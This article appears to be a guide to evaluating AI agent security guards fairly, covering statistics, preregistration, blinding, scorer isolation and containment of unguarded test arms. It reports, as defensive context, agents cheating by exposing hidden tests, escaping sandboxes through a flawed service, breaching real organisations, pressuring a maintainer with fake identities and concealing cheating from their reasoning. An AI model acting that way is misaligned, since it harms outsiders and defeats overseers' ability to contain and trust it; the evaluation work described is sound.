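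In the *matched test*, both arms use the same set of keys, so each case has the same tool order with and without the defense. Each key then gives one difference in attack success. If the defense did nothing, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative. With eight keys, the chance that all eight point the same way is

**2 ÷ 2⁸ ≈ 0.8%**

Bounite and Iklassov used this test to settle the question about the sandwich defense, with keys and an analysis fixed beforehand. On Llama-3.1-8B, the defense lowered attack success under all eight keys, by 4.8 points on average. Because they tested two agents, they doubled the p-value, to 0.016. They found no clear effect on the second agent, Qwen3.5-9B. The defense therefore helps Llama-3.1-8B a little, which neither the single runs nor the margin test could establish.

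This p-value accounts for chance in the tool order but not for the choice of the 400 cases, which were held fixed. Evaluators who want to generalize to other attacks still need an interval calculated from scenarios or groups of scenarios. The matched test also took 16 full runs of the benchmark instead of two.

Randomizing the order doesn't remove the variation in hosted models. When Bounite and Iklassov repeated identical runs through Google's service, 13.8% of outcomes changed for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.1% for Gemini 4 Argon. Evaluators who use hosted models should run the unguarded arm twice with identical settings before they compare anything, because any difference between those two runs can't be due to the guard.

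### Runs that fail and agents that do nothing

Agent Security Bench records only whether an attack succeeded, so a run that crashes counts as a failed attack. This happened when Bounite and Iklassov tested the markers on Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3.5-9B. The benchmark's message format didn't work with these models, and the server rejected all 400 requests in each of four runs. The benchmark reported an attack success rate of 0%, although no attack had reached a model.

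The margin test would not have caught this error by itself. Without a defense, attacks on Qwen3.5-9B succeed about 20% of the time, so the markers would have appeared to lower the rate by about 20 points at both seeds, far more than the margin. With the format fixed, the effect was about 8 points.

Partial failures are harder to notice. In one run with the markers, the server rejected 71 of the 400 requests to Mistral-Nemo-12B. The benchmark reported 30.0% attack success, compared with 30.5% without the markers, so they seemed to make no difference. Among the 320 cases that reached the model in every run, attack success was 30.3% without the markers and 35.6% with them.

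Bounite and Iklassov therefore score failed runs as inconclusive and report how many there were. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026), a study of attacks on single agents and groups of agents, uses the same label when an agent never encountered the attack and gave no security warning. Leaving out inconclusive runs can distort the comparison if one arm has more of them. Evaluators can limit the comparison to scenarios that worked in both arms, then check whether the conclusion would still hold if every excluded run had gone against it.

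If an agent receives the attack and makes no tool call, the run is valid and no breach occurred, but the agent may have stopped working. Where a defense passed the margin test and lowered attack success, 35% to 69% of the stopped attacks ended without any tool call. The highest figure comes from the warning on Mistral-Nemo-12B. The agent used a tool in 94.6% of cases without the warning and in 40.8% with it. Often it wrote a plan as text instead.

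The warning may still have made the agent safer when it did act, since attack success in those cases fell from 32.8% to 11.9%. The markers on Qwen3.5-9B showed no such benefit. They cut the share of cases with a tool call from 80.8% to 44.2%, but attacks in those cases succeeded about as often (24.5% without the markers and 26.0% with them). These comparisons are only suggestive, because the cases in which the defended agent still acts may be easier or harder to attack than the rest. If the agent mostly stops acting in the cases that are easiest to attack, attack success will fall among the remaining cases even if the defense has no effect on them.

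## Rules that keep the comparison honest

An evaluator who wants a particular result can make almost every choice described so far to favor it. The company that sells a guard gains from a large effect and may be the only one to have tested the guard. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* reports that 83% of the claimed defenses lacked independent verification in the AI Risk Quadrant, a 2026 assessment of 100 commercial and public agents. Verification required only evidence from public sources, not a new test by an outsider.

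### Who gains and what they control

A guard's maker can inflate the measured effect by raising the unguarded breach rate or lowering the guarded one. A critic, such as a competitor, can shrink it by doing the reverse.

| What the evaluator controls | To make the guard look better | To make it look worse |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt in the unguarded arm | Encourage the agent to misbehave | Add safety instructions, so there is little to prevent |
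| Attacks | Choose easy ones that the guard is known to stop | Choose ones that use paths the guard doesn't check |
| Guard's settings | Tune them on the test scenarios | Leave them unsuited to the task |
| Runs | Publish the best | Publish the worst |
| Definition of a breach | Leave out effects that the guard misses | Include effects it was never meant to stop |

Bounite and Iklassov also point out that if the scorer counts every rejected request as a stopped attack, a developer can raise a defense's score by having it make the model server reject requests.

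Critics can have motives too, which is a reason to check their evidence but doesn't make it wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of programming ability, no longer measured progress. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* pointed to a possible strategic motive, since a test whose answers have leaked can make a company's rivals look better.

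Even an honest evaluator can get a biased result if the control run happens to be lucky or unlucky. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, audited a benchmark in which software defends a simulated company network against a scripted attacker. The defenders learn by trial and error and are not language models, but many of the same problems affect tests of guards. They measured how much a simple supervisor improved one defender, then ran the unsupervised defender five more times. The original control run was the best of the six. The supervisor gained 415 points over that run and 455 over the average of all six. The lucky control made the supervisor look worse, but someone with a product to sell could have picked the unluckiest run to exaggerate the gain.

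The ten rules below make such choices harder to hide. If the evaluators release the necessary files, an outsider can check whether each rule was followed.

### Setting up the test

*The unguarded agent should have its normal prompt and settings.* If a developer tells only the unguarded agent to finish the task no matter what, the guard gets credit for preventing harm that the prompt caused. Subtler differences may matter too. METR (2026), an independent organization that tests AI models, believes the prompts in the surrounding software and the exact wording of a task can influence how often a model cheats.

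Settings can weaken a control just as much. KEEP, one of the two CAGE 4 defenders that Rice and colleagues reran, scores −187 when it draws its actions at random from its learned probabilities, which is how its developers' script runs it. It scores −552 when it always takes the most probable action, so changing that one setting could make KEEP look almost three times as bad.

Choosing a weak opponent can also make a new defender look better than it is. One published table compares a new defender, at −131.6, with a version of an older defender called H-MARL, at −181.6. Its developers report −129.5 for their best version, which is level with the new defender. Using the weaker version made a tie look like a clear win, though the choice may have been innocent.

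The two arms should differ only in the guard, and an outsider needs the full prompts and settings for both to check this. Evaluators who want an agent that misbehaves more often can encourage misbehavior equally in both arms and limit their claim to that agent.

*Evaluators should not present scripted outcomes as an agent's behavior.* A script that makes forbidden calls is a fair way to test a guard's rules, and Liu used one this way. But it can't show how often an agent would make those calls. If a maker describes the script as "the agent", the unguarded breach rate is 100% by design, and the guard seems to solve a problem that may rarely occur. Outsiders can ask for the model's raw output from every episode and rerun a sample with the same model. If the forbidden call is exactly the same every time, they should suspect a script.

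*Someone other than the guard's author should write the attacks or hold some back.* An author who has seen the attacks can add a rule for each one, and the guard will then stop every attack in the test but perhaps few others. The test should therefore use attacks the author has not seen, even if those attacks stay fixed during the test. Whether attackers can adapt to the guard is a separate question.

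The programming benchmark *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach. Deng and colleagues collected 1,865 problems from 41 code repositories, published the problems from 11 and kept those from the other 30 private. They release results for the 18 private repositories that belong to startups.

An outsider can check who wrote the attacks and when the guard's author first had access to them. If the guard has a much smaller effect on held-back attacks than on published ones, that suggests its author tuned it to the published set. The guard's author also needs some protection, since a hostile attack writer could use only paths that the guard doesn't cover. The guard's author should therefore state before the test what the guard is supposed to stop.

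*Evaluators should finalize the scenarios, code and analysis before the runs, and publish a hash of them.* A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and even a tiny change to the file gives a different one. Evaluators can keep the attacks secret until the runs are over, then release the files so that anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that nothing changed. The developer in the August 2026 forum post used a hash in this way to commit to one version of a monitor's detector.

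Before the evaluation begins, evaluators should write down the main measure, the number of episodes, the rule for excluding runs and the wording of the claim under test. Researchers call this preregistration. Without it, an evaluator can try several measures and present the most favorable one as the original goal.

Some choices should be random, such as the key that determines the order of an agent's tools. Bounite and Iklassov propose two ways to stop evaluators from picking a key that happens to favor their claim. Evaluators can publish a hash of the key together with the claim and the analysis, then reveal the key with the results, or they can take the key from a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes random numbers on a schedule. The beacon is safer if the evaluators commit to using a number it has not yet published, because someone who chooses a key privately can try several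 before publishing the hash of one.

A late commitment is still useful if evaluators report which results they had already seen. Rice and colleagues trained KEEP from scratch four times and had to choose which run to continue. They fixed the choice on October 19, 2026, when they had read the latest scores for only one of the four. Readers can therefore judge how much those scores could have influenced the choice.

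An evaluator can publish hashes of ten different plans in ten places and later reveal only the plan that worked. A public registry that lists every plan under the evaluator's name makes this much harder.

### Scoring the runs

*The same scorer should judge both arms, with the arm labels hidden.* A scorer who hopes the guard works may excuse a borderline case in the guarded arm but count the same behavior as a breach in the unguarded arm. If each arm has a different scorer, even unbiased scorers can differ enough to create a false effect.

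An audit of SWE-Bench Pro suggests how much the choice of reviewer can affect a comparison. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes the two reviews behind this estimate. In one, AI agents examined the suspicious tasks and a human made the final decision, which led to 200 of the 731 public tasks being judged flawed. In the other, five experienced developers reviewed the same cases and counted 249. The reviews agreed in 74% of cases. If evaluators used one kind of reviewer for the guarded arm and the other for the unguarded arm, a gap of this size would produce a difference of almost 7 percentage points even if the guard had no effect.

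Evaluators can hide which arm a transcript came from by shuffling the transcripts and removing the guard's name and its block messages. This often fails, because an agent's repeated attempts at the same call reveal that something blocked it. Scoring runs with rules that check only the final state of files and servers avoids most of this problem. If a judge has to read transcripts, an outsider can ask the judge to guess which arm each one came from. When the arms are the same size and clearly more than half the guesses are right, the blinding has failed.

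*Effects should be measured outside the guard's own log.* The supervisor that Rice and colleagues tested orders a defender to restore compromised machines, but the CAGE 4 simulator silently discards any order that arrives while the defender is busy with an earlier action. With a harsher attacker than the standard one, only 60.5% of the supervisor's orders to the KEEP defender took effect, and 35.8% of those to the H-MARL defender. A log of orders would have counted the discarded ones too. The benchmark's record doesn't reveal the problem either, because it shows a discarded order as "Sleep".

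At first, orders spread out over time appeared to do 2.6 times as much good per order as orders sent in a burst. Rice and colleagues then changed the supervisor so that it gave orders only when the defender was free. With this change, the burst did better overall, and the two were close in benefit per order carried out. The earlier difference was mostly due to how many orders the simulator discarded.

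A guard's log may record a call as blocked even though the program ran it. Outsiders should therefore be able to recount the breaches from the servers' records and the final state of the files, without the guard's log.

*The scorer should be out of the agent's reach.* The CAGE 4 evaluation script adds up the points reported by code in each submission. According to an open bug report that Rice and colleagues cite, a submission could therefore rewrite its own score. They don't say that anyone has done so.

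Language-model agents do exploit weaknesses in tests. In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

Cheating can also bias a comparison between two arms. Suppose a guard blocks access to the files containing a task's tests. The unguarded agent can then cheat on ordinary tasks and the guarded one can't, so the guard appears to reduce how much work gets done, even if both agents would do equally well without cheating. Keeping the scorer and its answers on a separate machine prevents this. An outsider can check the separation with a script that takes the agent's place and tries to read the answers or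 change a score.

### Reporting the results

*Evaluators should report failed and disputed runs separately.* In METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, the same runs gave three very different estimates of the model's *time horizon*, depending on the rule for disputed runs. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time.

| How METR treated cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
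|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | – |

Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. An evaluator with an interest in the result could have published just one of them, and each comes from a rule that sounds defensible.

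The disputed episodes in a guard test include crashes, timeouts and cases where the agent never received the attack. Evaluators should decide how to treat these inconclusive episodes before the test starts, and report how many occurred in each arm. An outsider can then check that the breaches, clean episodes and inconclusive episodes in each arm add up to the planned number.

*Evaluators should publish all the runs, including those in which the guard did worse than the control.* *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models. The site let a few providers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Experiments on the real site confirmed that submitting several versions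 can improve a provider's ranking, even when the versions are identical or nearly identical.

The same selection can make a useless guard look effective. If an evaluator repeats a whole test ten times and publishes the best result, that result will on average be

**true effect + 1.54 × standard error**

The 1.54 is the expected maximum of ten random draws from a standard normal distribution. In a new invented case, each arm has 100 independent episodes and a true breach rate of 40%. The standard error of the difference is 6.9 points, so the best of ten tests will show an effect of about 11 points on average, even though the guard does nothing. The chance that at least one of the ten shows a benefit significant at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%.

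Variation between runs can easily produce small differences in a ranking. The top two entries on the CAGE 4 leaderboard are 4.65 points apart, but Rice and colleagues found gaps of up to 14.9 points between runs of the same KEEP defender on the same scenarios.

Outsiders can't easily find unpublished runs, but they can compare the number of published runs with the number in the plan and ask for the model provider's usage records, which should roughly match. Rice and colleagues list the results of 123 sets of runs, including some that their text doesn't discuss, and report an early error that had counted almost all of KEEP's successful repairs as mistakes. Disclosures like these don't prove that a list is complete, but they make selective reporting less likely.

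*A claim should cover only what was tested.* H-MARL scores −136 against the standard CAGE 4 attacker and −843 against the harsher attacker that Rice and colleagues designed. Neither result supports the general claim that H-MARL protects the network.

A narrow definition can be used to support a broad claim. Rice and colleagues scored KEEP's machine repairs in two ways. They found that 45.6% were correct if an attacker had to be on the machine, and 71.6% if an alert only had to have named the machine since its last repair. The equivalent trick for a guard is to count a leaked password only if the agent sends it unencoded, then claim that the guard prevents leaks.

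Rice and colleagues also checked whether five published tables of CAGE 4 results state

- which version of the software produced each score
- how the evaluators sampled the runs and how much the scores varied
- what they scored, in which scenario and by what rule
- which attacker they used.

None of the five tables includes all four. The paper's checklist adds a fifth item, whether the counts cover actions a defender requested or actions that took place. For a guard, the same list would cover the versions of the guard and the agent, the attacks, the number of runs, the definition of a breach and the source of the counts.

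The guard's configuration belongs on this list too. According to Help Net Security, the AI Risk Quadrant found that the same platform can score very differently depending on which build the assessors examine. A result for a guard with the vendor's settings may not apply to a customer who has changed them.

### Published attacks and secret ones

Once attacks are public, developers can train on them. If the agent's model has learned to refuse them, the guard has nothing left to prevent. If only the guard was trained on them, it will look better than it is.

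Programming tests have already had this problem. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) calls the benchmark "increasingly contaminated". According to The Decoder, three leading models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had memorized some of the original solutions.

Keeping the attacks secret prevents outsiders from checking whether the scenarios are fair or whether the attacks work at all. One compromise is to give the secret set to a third party with no stake in the guard. The third party runs both arms, publishes a hash of the set, and releases the attacks when it replaces them. Outsiders can't inspect the test until that release, but they can then confirm that the third party used the attacks it committed to.

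The third party can also run a public set of attacks and compare the guard's effect on the public and private sets. This comparison is most informative if the third party creates both sets by randomly splitting a single pool of attacks. The private problems in SWE-Bench Pro come from different repositories than the public ones, so a difference in scores could mean that the private code is harder, not that models have memorized the public answers.

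Legal barriers offer weaker protection. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* takes its public and held-out problems from code under strong copyleft licenses, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code. Scale Labs hoped the licenses would deter AI companies from training on that code. But The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis removed the benchmark from its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied solutions from a project's commit history, the record of past changes to its code. A license on training data can't prevent an agent from finding the answer during the test. Evaluators of guards should therefore search each scenario for leftover attack descriptions and answers before they run it.

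### Bad scenarios and outside reruns

Preregistration does not fix a bad scenario. Human reviewers verified every task in SWE-Bench Pro, and in February 2026 OpenAI recommended it as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified. Less than five months later, about 30% of its tasks were found to be broken. One task description asked for a single space where the hidden test expected two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail. Evaluators who had hashed this task in advance would have recorded the same wrong result.

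Other tasks had tests so lax that incomplete solutions passed. By July, top models scored 80.3% on the public tasks. Even by the lower of the two counts of flawed tasks, only about 73% of the tasks were sound, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed some of the flawed ones.

A guard test can itself be faulty. For example, an attack may depend on a mail server that nobody switched on, or a scorer may count a harmless file as a leak. If evaluators discover such a fault after the runs, they can report the planned result alongside a second one that excludes the faulty scenarios from both arms. Whoever decides what to exclude should not know how each scenario ended. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes a similar norm for programming benchmarks, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include audit results, checks for leaked answers, any hidden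 requirements in the tests, and a second score on any cleaner subset.

Fixing a benchmark makes new scores no longer comparable with old ones. When someone reported an inconsistency in how CAGE 4 penalizes repairs, the maintainers replied that they would probably leave the code alone for this reason. Evaluators of a guard can usually avoid this problem by fixing the scenario and running both arms again.

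Reruns by a third party are the best remedy for most of these problems, if the third party is free to publish what it finds. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal staff to approve its post. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change any conclusions. But it also says that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. An evaluator and a guard's maker can avoid this ambiguity by agreeing before the test that the evaluator may publish any result.

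A rerun also requires access to the system. Rice and colleagues could rerun KEEP, which placed fifth in the original competition, because its developers had released it. None of the four teams that placed higher had released their code or trained defenders.

The reruns came close to the published scores. KEEP scored −191.3 in the rerun and −193.7 in the published results, while H-MARL scored −131.3 and −129.5. But the audit also found that about 41% of KEEP's lost points came from a one-point penalty for each repair, which the benchmark's reward tables don't list. When Rice and colleagues ran both defenders on the same scenarios, this penalty accounted for about 40 points of the 51-point gap between them. Rerunning the official script would have confirmed the scores without revealing the penalty, so a third party that wants to know what a result means also has to read the scoring code.

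## Running unguarded agents safely

Anyone who reruns a guard test also has to rerun the unguarded arm, which is the most dangerous part of the experiment because evaluators switch off a protection and repeatedly run attacks they expect to succeed. The 60 breaches in the invented example's unguarded arm are acceptable only if something other than the guard keeps them from hurting anyone. In 2026, agents that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), OpenAI and Anthropic were testing took unauthorized actions against real people or organizations while some of their usual safeguards were off.

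### Guard and containment

Containment keeps a breach inside the test from having any effect outside it, while the guard under test affects whether the breach happens at all. In a test where an agent might send a secret to an attacker, the secret should be fake and the attacker's server should be a stand-in on the same sealed network. The scorer can then record a breach without anyone losing anything. Containment is too tight if it stops the request before it reaches the stand-in server, because then neither arm can have a breach.

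Containment is the same in both arms, so it can't explain a difference between them. If the guard is itself a sandbox, evaluators need a second one around it, like the outer container that Singh and Srinivasa kept in every configuration. Otherwise, removing the guard removes the containment too. The same problem is harder to notice when evaluators rely on a classifier to keep an agent away from real websites and then switch the classifier off to see what the agent can do.

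### Three tests that reached real systems

Three reports describe tests of unguarded agents that went wrong: AISI's *Incident Report*, a technical report by OpenAI, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three organizations were measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. They turned off the classifiers that normally block such activity because these would have hidden what the models could do. None of the tests had a guarded arm.

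| Test | What was missing | What should have contained the agents | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Developers' cyber classifiers | Virtual machines, plus a task prompt that named the permitted targets | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Cyber classifiers, production system prompts and automatic review of tool calls | Containers without direct internet access | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
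| Anthropic, from April 2026 | Classifiers and the usual monitoring | A partner's test network that was supposed to be offline | Agents breached three organizations in six runs |

AISI had given its agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. No agent tried to break out of its virtual machine into AISI's own systems, but the virtual machines did not protect people outside. According to OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the seven models in the test, nobody had told the agents how they could and could not use the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it writes that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow".

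Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol produced the other two. The actions occurred in 9 of 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) and 1 of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). These rates are hard to interpret because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them. The open network therefore damaged the experiment as well as endangering outsiders. In a guard test, such leftovers could carry over from one arm to the other.

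OpenAI's agents had no direct internet connection, but they could fetch software through a shared internal service. From July 8, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service to reach the internet, and between July 11 and 13 they compromised parts of Hugging Face. An unreleased research model did most of this, with some involvement from GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents also used the service to leave messages for each other, which let them share information between runs that should have been separate.

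Hard tasks seem to have made the agents more likely to break the rules. OpenAI's evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. This can't be the full explanation, since other agents broke the rules even with the right instructions. But evaluators can give agents less reason to test the containment by checking that every task has a permitted solution.

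Anthropic found its incidents by searching 141,006 earlier runs. It had told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, had left the connection open. The models still had their safety training. In the worst case, Claude Opus 4.7 gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data and continued its attack after recognizing that the company was real. The incidents occurred in six runs, about one in 23,500, but that rate doesn't show how the models behave when they can reach the internet, because many of the other runs may not have had access to it.

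Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked this behavior. That may well be true, but its post gives no supporting test results. Anthropic could test the claim by rerunning the same tasks in a sealed copy, with and without those safeguards.

### Developers' results with and without safeguards

OpenAI ran such a comparison after its incident. It built a new test of how often a model compromises systems outside its assigned scope, then used it to compare a generic research prompt with the production version of Codex, its coding agent, including the Codex system prompt. In preliminary experiments, the production setup could reduce the behavior to "less than one-percent relative to baseline". This could mean less than 1% of the original rate or a rate below 1%, and OpenAI doesn't give the original rate or the number of runs alongside the figure. Because both the prompt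 and the software around the model changed, the comparison can't separate their effects.

OpenAI also tested the reviewer that checks risky tool calls in Codex on recorded runs, and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the reviewer would have prevented a breach. The agents in the incident rarely gave up, so they might have found another route after being blocked.

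The system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model, reports a similar test. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards scored 48.2% on a measure of going beyond its scope, and Astra scored 0.0%. If Astra had its safeguards on, either the change of model or the safeguards could explain the drop. Separating the two effects would take four arms, with each model tested with and without the safeguards. The card also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. That result compares two models, so it doesn't measure what any guard contributes.

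Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that outside evaluators, including AISI, found much worse behavior than the launch announcement suggests.

### GPT-6 Astra with its classifiers off

In September 2026, AISI published a test of how often OpenAI's models carry out supply-chain attacks without being asked. These attacks insert malicious code into software that others rely on. The test environment was entirely simulated and, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, had no internet access. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that, with its cyber classifiers off, GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own runs, and GPT-5.5 never did.

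The smallest number of runs per model that fits both percentages is 48, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. If those were the counts and the runs were independent, a gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ 0.006). The test is therefore fairly good evidence that Astra carries out attacks more often than Sol under these conditions. It is weaker evidence about the reason, because completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, and Sol may have failed at attacks that Astra could finish.

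Astra often asked for permission and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment. It sometimes treated this ambiguous answer as approval and went ahead with an attack. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

The test can't show how well the classifiers work. If they stop every one of these attacks, their effect is 29.2 percentage points, and if they stop none, it is zero. To bring Astra down to the rate that Sol had without classifiers, they would have to stop

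**1 − 6.3 ÷ 29.2 ≈ 78%**

of Astra's attacks. Help Net Security reports AISI's view that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behavior, but a design goal is not a measurement. AISI would need a guarded arm with the classifiers switched on, and harmless security tasks in both arms.

### Building a sealed test

For many guards, the safest unguarded arm uses simulated tools. A simulated email tool, for example, can add messages to a list that the scorer reads but cannot send anything. AgentDojo's office, travel and banking tools work this way. Simulated tools are less suitable for agents that write and run their own code. These agents need a sealed network because they can bypass the tools and use the computer directly.

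OpenAI's incident shows that cutting the direct internet connection is not enough if the agent can reach a service that has one. Evaluators can copy the required software into the test environment beforehand instead of letting the agent fetch it through such a service. OpenAI now requires high-risk model code to run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls, so that a single flaw should no longer let an agent out.

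Evaluators also have to test the sandbox's isolation. Before each batch of runs, they can run a script in the agent's place that tries to reach an outside server they own. Anthropic believes that carefully checking all internet paths would have helped to reveal its problem sooner. *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, a March 2026 post by AISI, introduces a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of a container. AISI has also published a sandboxing toolkit and a set of principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse.

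Evaluators also need to check the names they invent. The fictional company that Opus 4.7 had to attack shared its name with a real website. *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke into a real site for the same reason in another Irregular test. Evaluators can search for existing uses of every company, domain and software package name they invent, or use domain endings such as ".test", which internet standards reserve for testing. An unused name can still cause harm if the agent can register it. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a real public registry under a name that had existed only in the exercise, and 15 real systems ran it.

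Running a guard in log-only mode requires the same containment as removing it, because every harmful call still goes through. Outside a sealed test, log-only mode is suitable only where a missed block does no real damage, such as with a rule against off-topic answers.

### Watching the runs and stopping them

In all three incidents, discovery took much longer than the first response. AISI ended all runs within an hour of its alert, but the unsanctioned actions had begun three days earlier. OpenAI detected suspicious internal activity on July 19, 11 days after agents began reaching the internet. Anthropic found its earliest incidents about three months after they happened.

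AISI is now adding monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions during a run. In a guard test, a monitor that blocks harmful calls inside the simulation acts as a second guard. It lowers the breach count in the unguarded arm, which makes the guard under test look less useful. The monitor should therefore only record what happens inside the simulation and intervene when an action could reach outside it.

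The monitor should watch tool calls and network traffic, because an agent's account of its own actions is unreliable. AISI found that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat, and that models often didn't mention the cheating in their reasoning or admit it later. OpenAI's expanded monitoring covers both reasoning and tool actions, and OpenAI says it would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

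An alert helps only if someone acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on June 27 a monitoring tool warned OpenAI about suspicious activity in the evaluation, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. After an outage in early July, OpenAI took the compromised service offline and fixed several weaknesses. It resumed its cyber tests on July 7, and agents were reaching the internet again the next day.

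Evaluators should write the stopping rule before the test, because staff who have to decide during an expensive one may be tempted to let it finish. Under OpenAI's new rule, the responsible teams must pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI is also working on software that ends an evaluation when nobody responds. A rule for restarting is just as necessary, and should require someone who didn't repair the seal to test it again.

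The stopping rule has to distinguish forbidden behavior inside the test from a threat to the outside world. In AISI's cyber evaluations, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an out-of-scope or prohibited action in 12.6% of runs, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). At that rate, about 25 of 200 runs would include such an attempt, so stopping at the first one would cut short almost every test. But contact with any real outside system should stop both arms at once.

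Stopping a test early can also distort the result. If evaluators stop as soon as the unguarded arm has many more breaches than the guarded one, they are likely to stop when chance has made the difference look larger than it is. Basing the stopping rule on containment failures avoids most of this problem. Evaluators should count the interrupted episodes as inconclusive and report when and why they stopped.

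### The cost in realism

A sealed test leaves out conditions that matter in real use. In December 2026, AISI reported that two Astra models with their safeguards disabled had taken over a simulated company network in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists what the network lacked, including cloud services, real users and a security team that could respond. Real attackers can also search for information and download tools online, which is why AISI had allowed internet access in July.

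A simulation also contains only the targets its designers thought of. AISI learned from the July incident that an agent might invent people to deceive a software maintainer, and a sealed test without simulated maintainers would have missed this. AISI says that finding failures not seen in earlier models remains an open problem.

Agents may also behave differently if they notice they are in a simulation, which AISI considers the main limitation of its September test. The signs of a simulation are hard to hide. In an April 2026 experiment, an agent in one of AISI's sandboxes identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it, despite initial countermeasures.

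An agent with real internet access may still believe its surroundings are fake. Mythos 5 was on the real internet when it published the malicious package, and it had noted that publishing it would be wrong if the internet was real. It then convinced itself that everything was staged, partly because the system date was in 2026. Anthropic had unintentionally taken on the risk of an open network, and the model still didn't behave as it would in real use.

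Realism also matters less for comparing two arms than for predicting how often breaches will happen in real use. If the simulation makes the agent somewhat more careful in both arms, evaluators can still see whether the guard stops the remaining attacks, though the size of the effect may not carry over to real use. The September test also produced attacks easily without internet access.

If an agent needs online material, evaluators can give it a saved copy of selected pages, which is safer than a live connection through a filter. In May 2026, some of OpenAI's agents used a supposedly controlled web service to create a repository on Hugging Face with other people's login tokens. A live connection makes a guard test more realistic, but the added realism is rarely worth that risk.

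Mistakes in a sealed test also do much less harm. AISI's December network had a configuration error that gave the models more access than intended, much as Anthropic's tests had. But all the runs took place with the internet off, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, so no outside organization had to clean up after the test. AISI had to qualify its result and plan a corrected version of the network.
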